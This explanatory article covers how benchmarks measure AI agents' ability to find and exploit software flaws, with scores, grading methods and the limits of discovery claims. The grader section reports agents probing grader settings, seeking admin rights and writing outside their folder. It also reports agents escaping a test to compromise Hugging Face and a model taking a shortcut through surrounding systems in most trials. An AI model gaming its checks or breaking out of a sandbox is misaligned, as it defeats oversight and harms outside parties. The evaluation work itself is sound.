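One reason is that these agents were bad at exploitation. If an agent can exploit only 12.5% of described flaws, its success rate can't fall by more than 12.5 percentage points when the tester hides the descriptions, however badly it searches for flaws. The few flaws it can exploit are also likely to be easy to find. For example, an agent that can break only a badly written login form doesn't need a description to notice it.

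The other reason is that any way in counts. Suppose an application has several flaws, and the agent finds flaw $i$ with probability $f_i$ and then exploits it with probability $e_i$. If the flaws are independent, its chance of getting in somewhere is

$$P(\text{any success}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i e_i)$$

A description can make an agent do worse if it directs the agent to a flaw that is hard to exploit. For example, an agent might have a 30% chance of finding the flaw in the CVE record and a 10% chance of exploiting it once found. The login form might have another flaw, with chances of 50% and 80%. An agent without the description gets in 42% of the time, nearly always through the login form. An agent that has the description and works only on the described flaw gets in 10% of the time.

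In a run against a payroll application, the CVE record described a flaw on an inner page that let attackers insert their own database commands, but AutoGPT got in through a similar, easier flaw in the login form. The paper is inconsistent about whether AutoGPT had the description in this run, so it isn't clear whether it ignored the description or never saw it. Zhu and colleagues still attribute AutoGPT's better score without descriptions to easier flaws of this kind.

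T-Agent's results fit the same explanation. When it had to choose an attack without a description of the flaw, it seems to have relied on the one it was best equipped for. It had an automatic tool for inserting database commands, and reading the database made up 68% of its successes without the description, compared with 30% with it.

Accepting any method of attack also makes grading harder. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025), which shares some authors with CVE-Bench, identified two faults in CVE-Bench's grader. To detect one kind of database attack, in which the attacker makes the database pause, the grader looked for a pause command in the log. But a command can appear in the log without running, so agents got credit for failed attacks, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Agents could also contact the forbidden address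 directly, without attacking the website. When the researchers closed that shortcut, success rates fell by 10%.

We can't correct the published scores by subtracting these errors, because the 32.5 points are more than any success rate in the benchmark paper, and the audit describes the repairs as part of the benchmark's development. But the faults still matter when comparing settings. An agent could benefit from either fault without knowing anything about the flaw, so errors like these make the description of the flaw look less useful than it is.

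Grading errors can also lower scores. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reports that the grader crashed on several targets and the benchmark recorded the runs as failed attacks. He has an interest in this claim because he runs a company whose agent lost points this way, but others can easily check for such crashes.

A more capable agent may benefit more from hints on the same benchmark. Wizwand lists AXE, a February 2026 system, at 10% within five attempts without hints and 30% with partial information. This would be consistent with agents in the earlier results being too weak at exploitation to benefit much from the description.

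### What an address is worth

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) separates the hints more finely. It puts 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and tests six AI systems with three levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the application's address. The next level adds the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and the highest also adds the type of flaw on each page.

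Unlike CVE-Bench, this test counts a success only if the agent attacks the page listed in the answer key. The agents found some real flaws that nobody had reported, but these didn't count toward their scores.

GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex agent, exploited 16.1% of the flaws when given only the application's address and 33.0% when given the addresses of the vulnerable pages and the types of flaw. Across the six systems, most of the improvement came from the page addresses, which raised success by as much as 21.81 percentage points. Adding the type of flaw helped less, and inconsistently.

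We can use the formula to make a rough estimate of how often GPT-5.5 found the flaws by itself. If the hints replace the search completely, and GPT-5.5 is equally good at exploiting the flaws it finds and those it is told about, then

$$P(\text{find}) \approx \frac{16.1\%}{33.0\%} \approx 49\%$$

The true figure could be lower, because the flaws an agent finds by itself are probably easier to exploit than average. It could also be higher, because an agent that has to search has fewer of its 150 steps left for the exploit. Still, the estimate suggests that search and exploitation were both serious obstacles. Even when it was told the page and the type of flaw, GPT-5.5 failed on two thirds of the flaws.

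Agents tend to miss more of the flaws that take more interactions to reach. Liu and colleagues counted the interactions needed to get from the application's front page to each flaw, and GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away but only 11% of those six away. Agents tended to stay on the obvious pages and never reached functions that appear only after a user has logged in or placed an order, so they couldn't exploit flaws there, however good they were at writing exploits.

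Chance also affected the results. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the flaws in an average run, but over three runs it exploited 28.2% at least once. Different runs explored different parts of the same application, so someone who can repeat the search will find more flaws than the single-run average indicates.

Knowing where to attack helps less when the attack needs several steps. In another part of the benchmark, the agents started at the edge of a simulated company network and tried to take over the machines inside. A map of the network helped several agents only a little. GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when it also received specific CVE numbers or details of the weaknesses.

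### Are zero-days always harder?

Finding a flaw is sometimes harder than exploiting it, but not always. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding is harder. That fairly describes GPT-4's results on their 15 flaws, most of which were easy to exploit once explained. In the Firefox tests, however, Claude Opus 4.8 had the patches and triggered most of the flaws, but it struggled after the stages that a patch helps with and could rarely build a working exploit.

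Exploiting a given flaw is usually harder without a description of it. A perfectly sensible agent can't do better without the description, because it could ignore one that didn't help. Real agents may fixate on the description, as in the payroll example, so they could sometimes find the task easier without it.

Most claims about zero-days don't compare performance on the same flaw. Someone looking for a zero-day can often choose the target, for example by fuzzing a hundred programs and reporting whichever one crashes. A known-flaw test gives the agent a particular flaw, which may be in a browser with years of added defences.

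Free choice can make up for a low success rate. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in any given program. If it tries 300 programs and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

One agent can announce a zero-day, while another with a 40% chance of exploiting one described browser flaw may have nothing to announce, because it will fail more often than not. The second agent is probably still the better exploit writer.

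One zero-day was easier for GPT-5.5 than 40 of the n-days it was tested on. In the tests described earlier, it took control through only one of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, it discovered an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. The flaw let an attacker write files where they shouldn't be able to.

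The advantage disappears when the searcher needs a flaw in a particular target. Attacking Chrome with a zero-day is harder than attacking it with a published flaw, because the searcher must first find the flaw and then get past the same defences.

Zero-day and n-day exploitation share their later stages, but each can require skills that the other doesn't. Better exploit writing helps with both. If an agent's success rate on described flaws rises from 20% to 80%, and it finds 10% of the flaws in a target by itself, its success rate without descriptions rises from 2% to 8%. Better searching raises only the success rate without descriptions. An agent that searches for its own flaws and can choose an easy target may succeed without developing the skills needed to exploit a hardened browser.

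## How tests are built from known flaws

A tester can give every model the same target by picking a flaw that somebody has already found and fixed. Research on exploiting fixed flaws is older than language models. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), by David Brumley and colleagues, described a program that generated exploits for five Microsoft programs by comparing each with its patched version.

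### What a fixed flaw gives the tester

Known flaws come from software that people use, so the agent has to work through the same surrounding code as an attacker would. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) is a test built from 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. The median task has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code.

Using known flaws also ensures that there is something to find. If an agent searches current software for a week and reports nothing, it may have missed a flaw or there may have been none. With a known flaw, someone has already produced a file that crashes the program, which proves that the flaw exists and that an outsider can reach it. The crash doesn't prove that anyone could use the flaw to take control of the program, so some exploitation tasks may be impossible.

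The patch allows automatic grading because a program can run each attempt, such as a picture file meant to crash a photo viewer, on the flawed version and then on the repaired one.

| Old version | Repaired version | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Works | The file triggers the intended flaw |
| Crashes | Crashes | The file triggers another flaw, or the patch is incomplete |
| Works | Either | The attempt failed |

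The second run matters in practice because CyberGym's agents, each told to reproduce one particular flaw, produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched program. In 18 cases, the program crashed because the patch was incomplete. A strict grader would wrongly reject these correct answers, so Wang, Shi and colleagues replaced the patched version with a later one that fully fixed the flaw.

Comparing results on the flawed and repaired versions of a program is less conclusive for exploits than for crashes. An exploit often depends on exactly where one build of the program puts its code and data, and rebuilding the program can move them. If an exploit fails on the repaired version, the cause may be the patch, or the exploit may use a different flaw and fail only because the code or data moved. Some testers therefore also have a person or a language model check which flaw the exploit used.

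A tester can keep the flawed version of a program for years and run each new model on it, whereas live software changes every week. This takes some care, because updating one library the program depends on can break an exploit. Lee and Brumley locked the version of every component in ExploitBench, down to the day.

The tester also knows how many flaws there were. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes a search by a model that OpenAI offers to approved security testers. Nobody knows how many flaws it overlooked, so the 81 can't become a success rate. If a model succeeds on a fraction $p$ of $n$ known flaws, and those flaws are a fair sample of some larger group, the 95% margin of error is roughly

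$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error is plus or minus 23 percentage points for eight successes on 18 flaws, 15 points for 18 successes on 41, and 2.5 points for 157 successes on 898. Comparing two models on the same flaws is usually more precise, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

### Anthropic's test on Firefox

The June 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues shows how such a test runs from start to finish. They took 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. Fifteen shipped in Firefox 148 and three in Firefox 149, in February and March. For each flaw, the agent received:

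- the diff, without the regression test that Mozilla's developers had added (such a test checks that an error stays fixed, and it often contains an input that triggers the flaw)
- the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating
- a version of SpiderMonkey from before the fix and one from after it, both built with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory

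The agent did not receive the advisory, the original finder's crashing input or anything else from Mozilla's restricted bug report.

In the first stage, the agent had to crash the old version without crashing the new one. Six Claude models each had three attempts per flaw and up to three million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 and the older Claude Opus 4.5 on two.

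The difference between 14 and 11 could easily be chance. A longer run, in which the researchers gave three of the models 50 attempts at every flaw, separated them more clearly. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws on all 50 attempts, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

In the second stage, the agent started from a successful crash and had three more attempts to turn it into an exploit. As proof, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript inside the engine cannot open, which requires breaking out of the engine's restrictions and running its own machine instructions. The exploit also had to fail on the patched version.

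Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 14 flaws it had triggered (57%), and Opus 4.8 exploited two of the 11 it had triggered (18%). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one exploit each.

Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. These figures use the fastest of three attempts on each flaw, so a typical attempt would take longer. For example, if the time to success followed an exponential distribution with a mean of six hours, the fastest of three attempts would take two hours on average. An attacker could run three attempts at once and use whichever finished first, but would have to pay for all of them. The 12-hour figure also seems to apply only if the attacker works on every flaw at the same time, because the researchers timed each flaw separately.

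The target was a standalone version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs from a command line without the rest of the browser. In the full browser, web pages run inside a further sandbox, so an attacker who controls the engine usually needs a second exploit to control the machine. The engine is still a sensible target because it is the most common way into a browser in real attacks.

Anthropic chose the flaws, built the grader and tested only its own models. The secret file leaves little room for favouritism in grading, but the choice of flaws and budgets leaves more room. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much time the model would save an expert.

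### The same test without source code

Microsoft distributes Windows as compiled programs, without the source code that makes Firefox's patches easy to read. Xiao and colleagues repeated their test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that could each let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. They chose this type because the result is easy to check. The Windows command `whoami` prints the name of the current user, and after a successful attack it prints SYSTEM, the name of the most powerful account.

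The agent received what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch: the flawed and repaired programs, the advisory, Microsoft's public list of function names, an approximate reconstruction of the source code, and a list of the functions that had changed. The last two were made with free tools. The agent could try its ideas on a live Windows machine, which the researchers had set to crash as soon as something corrupted its memory.

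To grade an attempt, the researchers rebuilt the agent's program from its source code and ran it on a machine the agent had never accessed. A language model then reran the exploit, read the agent's transcript and judged whether the attack had used the assigned flaw.

| Model | Flaws triggered, of 21 | Full control, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
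| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 came close several times. It found ways to read and write the kernel's memory and to locate the kernel, but it couldn't combine them into a complete attack.

Mythos Preview produced 18 crashes for about $2,200 in total and eight full attacks for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. An attacker who needs an exploit for a specific flaw can't count on getting one at that average price, because 13 of the 21 flaws yielded no exploit in three attempts.

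Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". The crashes are weak evidence against the ratings because the ratings concern exploitation. The successful attack is better evidence, although a rating of "unlikely" allows for some exceptions.

### Three benchmarks

Three larger public tests use the same basic method but cover different stages of an attack. The limits in this table come from the original papers.

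| | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1,507 in open-source projects | 41 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 898: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel |
| Main information for the agent | Description and source code | Description, source code and diff | Description, source code and an input that triggers the flaw |
| Success | A crash in the flawed version only | Up to 16 capabilities, ending with running the attacker's code | Reading a secret by running unauthorised code, through the intended flaw |
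| Defences such as ASLR | Not tested | On | Off by default |
| Limit | 100 steps | 300 turns, best of three runs | Two hours, one run |

In CyberGym, an AI only has to make the program crash. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The service keeps the input that caused each crash and checks every day whether it still causes the crash. To find each fix, Wang, Shi and colleagues searched the code changes from the day the input stopped working. They then had a language model turn the developer's note about the fix into a description with a median length of 24 words. They cite an earlier estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

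ExploitBench gives the agent the diff, which makes the faulty code easy to find, and grades everything after that. For example, to check that an exploit can read memory at any address, the grader writes a random number somewhere in memory, gives the exploit the address and compares the answer with the number. It repeats the check three times with the memory rearranged, and all three must succeed.

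This finer grading shows how far a model gets before it fails. In Lee and Brumley's main runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside V8's sandbox for 16 of the 41 flaws but never got outside it. Claude Haiku 4.5 built no primitives. A test that counted only complete exploits would have given both models zero.

ExploitGym gives the AI an input that triggers the flaw, which is what CyberGym asks it to produce. The AI must then obtain a secret held by the target, as in Anthropic's Firefox test, and a language model checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview obtained the secret on 226 of the 898 tasks, but used the intended flaw on only 157 of those. GPT-5.5 obtained it on 210 and used the intended flaw on 120 of those.

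Mythos Preview leads by 37 tasks if only the intended flaw counts and by 16 if any flaw does. Counting only the intended flaw is a better measure of skill at exploiting a given flaw, while counting any flaw is a better measure of whether an attacker would get in.

### The latest scores

Most of the latest scores come from OpenAI, which also ran some of Anthropic's models. The September 2026 results below are from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model at the time. For CyberGym, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports the scores that accompanied GPT-5.5-Cyber's full release in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

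| Test | Date | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8%, GPT-5.5 81.8% |
| ExploitBench | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, Claude Opus 5 70% |
| ExploitGym | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, Claude Opus 5 22.0% |
| ExploitGym | November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1% |

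The Fable 5.1 score comes from its Mythos version, which has fewer safeguards.

An ExploitBench score is a model's average result over 41 flaws, including partial credit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, a flaw counts as 100% if any of five attempts runs the attacker's code, and otherwise as the share of the 16 capabilities that the model showed. A model can therefore earn a fairly high score with few complete exploits. In the spring, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 44% of the flaws, but The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives its average as 9.55 capabilities out of 16, or 60%.

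ExploitGym scores depend heavily on the settings. GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of the flaws in the original two-hour runs and 25.95% in OpenAI's own set-up, according to Neowin. For its September results, OpenAI replaced the time limit with a token cap for its own models. It also used a revised version of the benchmark, which has 869 flaws and keeps the agent offline.

Even scores from the same company can be hard to compare. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, but in November OpenAI reported only 32.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The revised rules are a more likely explanation for the drop than weaker exploitation ability. Comparisons within one set of results are much more reliable.

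OpenAI's largest exploitation figure includes both known and previously unknown flaws. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model triggered 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and exploited 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. The other 360 were known, so the total is partly a measure of discovering new flaws.

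### Flaws the model may remember

A model may have memorized a known flaw from its training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. In one case, the model received the description and patch for a V8 flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw and used that one to run its own code.

Contamination seemed to matter less in 2025. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared how often four models reproduced flaws disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, and found no statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. But there were only 88 to 142 newer flaws for each model, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Even GPT-4.1's drop from 9.7% to 5.6% was not statistically significant.

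Copying a published exploit word for word would rarely work on ExploitBench, because the grader rearranges memory between rounds. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit through them. Some evidence also suggests that Mythos Preview did more than remember. Cheng and colleagues report that, for one flaw, it carried out a plan that Lee had privately discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Nothing about that technique was public. Neither point rules out help from memory, since a model can recall a general method or, as Astra did, another flaw.

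The usual remedy is to use flaws newer than the model's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's very low score to the 300-turn limit and reports a score of 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits.

Memory explains at most part of Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0%, and that part could be large or very small. The newer test is harder because it requires running code in V8 and in official Chrome releases, and OpenAI notes that some of the flaws may not allow this at all. The scoring also seems to differ. The 100% takes the best of five attempts at each flaw, but 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, so the newer score must either average several attempts or give partial credit.

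New flaws also become less useful for testing over time, since the summer's V8 flaws may be in the training data of the next generation of models. Each new set is small because one program has only so many serious flaws in three months. A tester can instead write new software containing flaws that no model has seen, but then the test doesn't use software that people actually use.

### Which flaws get into a test

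Testers can include a flaw in a benchmark only if they can rebuild the old software and trigger the flaw again. For ExploitGym, Wang, Schiller and colleagues collected 403 candidate flaws in V8 that had both a triggering input and an identified patch, and kept 185 of them. CyberGym includes only errors that a tool like AddressSanitizer can detect, mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs, so it could not have included the missing permission check in the WordPress plugin.

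The choice of flaws can make a test easier or harder. Some of ExploitGym's kernel flaws come from a Google programme that rewards working exploits, so those flaws are certainly exploitable. Others come from fuzzers and may allow nothing more than a crash. In V8, agents did better on flaws reported by people than on flaws found by a fuzzer, probably because people tend to report the more serious ones.

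Adding flaws from other sources helps, but it can introduce a new bias. ExploitGym includes some flaws that people found by reading code and that had no triggering input. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to create those inputs, so any flaws the model couldn't trigger were probably left out.

The safest remedy is to report each type of flaw separately and keep the conclusions narrow. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 overall but exploited only 12 kernel flaws, compared with GPT-5.5's 22. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), Brumley cautions that his own benchmark's results on Chrome may not carry over to web applications.

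### Other flaws and attacks on the grader

When agents in ExploitGym used the wrong flaw, they had usually noticed a more useful one close to the assigned flaw and switched to it. More rarely, an agent concluded that the assigned flaw was impossible to exploit and searched the program for another. These exploits are real and sometimes impressive, but they don't show whether the agent can exploit the assigned flaw.

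ExploitGym uses a language-model judge to catch successful runs that exploited an unrelated flaw. Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 58 successful runs by hand. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge gave credit for an exploit of an unrelated flaw.

Only the Claude judge graded Mythos Preview, so the judge's mistakes affect the headline result. In the hand-labelled sample, the judge wrongly passed two of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At the same rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. The sample is too small for a precise correction, but the error is probably minor.

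ExploitBench uses no judge. It compares the flawed and patched versions when it grades crashes, but its checks for primitives and control show only what an exploit can do, not which flaw it used. Astra could therefore earn credit with a flaw it remembered. Running the finished exploit on the patched version as well would probably have caught this, since the remembered flaw would normally still be there.

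Some agents attack the grader. Lee and Brumley searched the records of 615 runs and found 19 cases of agents looking for the grader's settings or trying to gain administrator rights, and two cases of agents trying to write outside their own folder. Some of these may have been innocent attempts to install a tool. All the attempts failed because the agents had no administrator rights and could write only to their own folder. The grader also runs each submission against clean copies of the software that the agent cannot change. Anthropic's Windows test used a fresh machine because an agent could otherwise have replaced `whoami` with a program that always prints SYSTEM.

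An agent may also attack systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a version of the hardest tasks that offered a shortcut through the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to take the shortcut in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The revised ExploitGym keeps agents offline partly to prevent such escapes.

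### Targets that nobody is defending

In all these tests, the agent can crash the target hundreds of times unnoticed, whereas an attacker on a real network might have only one attempt before setting off an alarm. Lee and Brumley also leave out two later steps: turning an exploit into a usable attack that avoids security software, and making it reliable when the attacker doesn't know exactly which version the victim runs.

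Testers can partly correct for this by turning on the target's technical defences. With ExploitGym's defences on, 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 successful V8 exploits still worked, but only 25 of its 107 exploits for ordinary programs did. A single percentage reduction for defences would therefore be wrong for both kinds of target.

Even a test with technical defences may lack an active defender. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a hardened company network with automatic security software on its machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run. But the network had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and shut the intruder out. Adding one would fix this, but the test would then partly measure the defenders' skill.

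### When models reach the top score

The best score on CyberGym rose from about 20% in 2025 to 85.6% in June 2026. On ExploitBench, the best publicly available model in May could take control through only one of the 41 flaws, but by September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score. OpenAI has also retired CVE-Bench as too easy. A saturated test can no longer show which of two strong models is better, or whether the next one has improved.

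When models succeed every time, testers can measure how much effort each success takes. Both Astra models succeeded on the AI Security Institute's network in every run, but the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Testers can also make the task longer. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers both finding a flaw and writing the patch for it.

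Models can still improve on ExploitGym, where the best score is 48.5%, but nobody knows by how much. The benchmark has no working exploit for many of its flaws, and some may be impossible to exploit. If only 60% were exploitable, a model that scored 48.5% would already have solved about four fifths of the solvable tasks.

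## How the discovery of unknown flaws is measured

Unlike a test on known flaws, a search for unknown ones shows how many flaws a model found but not what share of the total they make up. Nobody has a list of the flaws that remain, so a model that reports 40 flaws in a program may have found nearly all of the program's flaws or very few.

### Five findings that became one

Even the number of flaws found is uncertain until somebody has checked the reports. In May 2026, the developers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and servers, received an analysis of their code by Claude Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his colleagues spent several hours checking them and accepted one, with a low severity rating. Three of the others were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation, and the fourth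 was an ordinary bug.

Curl had more flaws than this small yield suggested, even though people had tested its code for years and other AI tools had recently led to between 200 and 300 fixes. In November, an automatic scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 more vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 41 of the reports described real problems. Some of these may be in code written after May. The others were already there, and were either missed in the earlier search or judged not worth reporting.

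The curl team accepted five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three reports described no bug. The remaining report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner was therefore right 91% of the time if any real bug counts as a find, and 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count. The team had become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, so more of these reports would probably have qualified a year earlier.

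A report can also be correct but not new. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Models also sometimes report the same flaw more than once. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the company's published totals fell in November because many reported findings duplicated its other findings and it had withdrawn others. Counting CVE numbers instead doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic (2026) lists one FreeBSD finding under two CVE numbers, while some other flaws have none because their maintainers fixed them without an advisory.

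Outsiders must often wait months to check a finding, because the details stay secret until there is a fix. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which is a short fingerprint computed from the report's text. Once the full report is public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic had that exact text when it published the hash. This rules out inventing a discovery afterwards, but it doesn't show that the finding is correct.

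After a flaw is published, it can't be used to test discovery again, because later models may have read about it. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, says in *FrontierCyber*, its announcement of a test, that live searches don't qualify as a benchmark. The results of these searches also depend on the choice of target, the timing, the tools and luck.

### Known flaws with the description hidden

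A test that withholds the descriptions of known flaws has an answer key. If those flaws became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model has to find them itself.

Cheng and colleagues did this with an updated version of SCONE-bench, a test on smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules, so a flaw in one can let a stranger take the money. The test used 12 contracts whose exploitation was reported after 1 January 2026, later than the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. Each model had eight attempts per contract to find a flaw and steal the funds in a local simulation. The researchers converted the stolen amounts into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

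Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The simulation makes grading easy because success depends only on whether the money moves, so nobody has to judge a written report.

The dollar total is a poor measure of skill because it depends on how much money each contract held. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from being the only model to exploit every contract, so a single contract that holds a lot of money can change the result considerably. Its success rate of 12 out of 12 is also uncertain. If the contracts are a fair sample of some larger group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 100%.

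The bigger limitation is that a real thief had already robbed every contract in the set. The models were therefore searching code that certainly contained a flaw, and one that somebody had already managed to find. A false alarm used up only one of their eight attempts. In a live search, most of the code may be sound, and every false alarm takes up somebody's time.

Hiding the description of a flaw also works only if the agent can't look it up. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and two browser engines, V8 and Firefox's SpiderMonkey. The agents were told which source files to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of crash to expect, but were not given the original report or the input that triggered the flaw. In early runs with internet access, some agents opened the fix for the flaw they were supposed to discover.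 GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs and 106 in later offline runs. For the offline runs, the researchers also changed the grading and stopped agents from using administrator rights where the flaw didn't require them, so internet access explains only part of the difference.

GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the 344 tasks, with 90 minutes for each. However, hints narrowed the search to particular files, and some of the flaws had been public for years.

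### Flaws that the testers plant

Testers can also get a denominator by adding the flaws themselves. A tester who puts 20 flaws into a program knows how many there are and where, and no model can have read about them. Running the model on a copy without the added flaws shows how often it raises false alarms. The tester also knows roughly how hard each flaw is, which Irregular acknowledges is an advantage over its own method.

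However, planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. The flaws that remain in a program like curl have survived years of review and fuzzing, which newly planted flaws have not. If the tester starts from a public program, a model that remembers the original might notice the altered lines without understanding why they are dangerous. Writing a new program avoids this, but new test programs tend to be small. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism of tests based on hacking competitions.

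A model that finds 15 of 20 planted flaws has perhaps found three quarters of the program's natural flaws too, but only if both kinds are equally hard to find. If the planted flaws are easier to find, this figure will be too high, and the program will have more undiscovered flaws than estimated.

### Searches of current software

Live discovery avoids artificial targets by having AI systems look for unknown flaws in real software. One system that Lee and colleagues mention is Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that drew attention in 2024 by finding flaws in the database program SQLite. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had a list of such discoveries, including a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that encodes and decodes video. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem.

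An example like this is good evidence that a model can find something other methods missed, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds or how many wrong reports came with the right one. The security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised this objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security from the same month. They called the announcement a "highlight reel" and asked for the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but it had not said how often the model flagged sound code. Schneier and Lie pointed to research in which similar models caught nearly every real flaw but also invented plausible flaws in code that was already fixed.

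Their objection matters because a model can find every flaw in a program by flagging every line. Someone else would then have to do all the work of separating the real flaws from the false alarms.

Anthropic has since published much better figures from its scans of open-source software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives results for the flaws that Mythos Preview itself rated high or critical. Anthropic's dashboard gives totals up to 2 November for all the company's models and all severities. Outside security firms did nearly all the checking for the May figures and all of it for the November figures.

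| | May 2026, rated high or critical by the model | November 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Judged high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) | Not part of this total |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone has checked it. In May there were 23,019 candidates of all severities, and Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, reported that number as vulnerabilities found. He also gave Anthropic's projection of almost 3,900 as the number of severe candidates that would prove real. In fact, it is the number that would prove both real and severe:

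$$6{,}202 \times 62.4\% \approx 3{,}870$$

If a flaw only has to be real, the same calculation gives about 5,600. Both projections assume that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones, which may be wrong because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious. For the same reason, we can't apply the 94.2% to all 37,966 candidates in November, more than 31,000 of which the firms had not reviewed.

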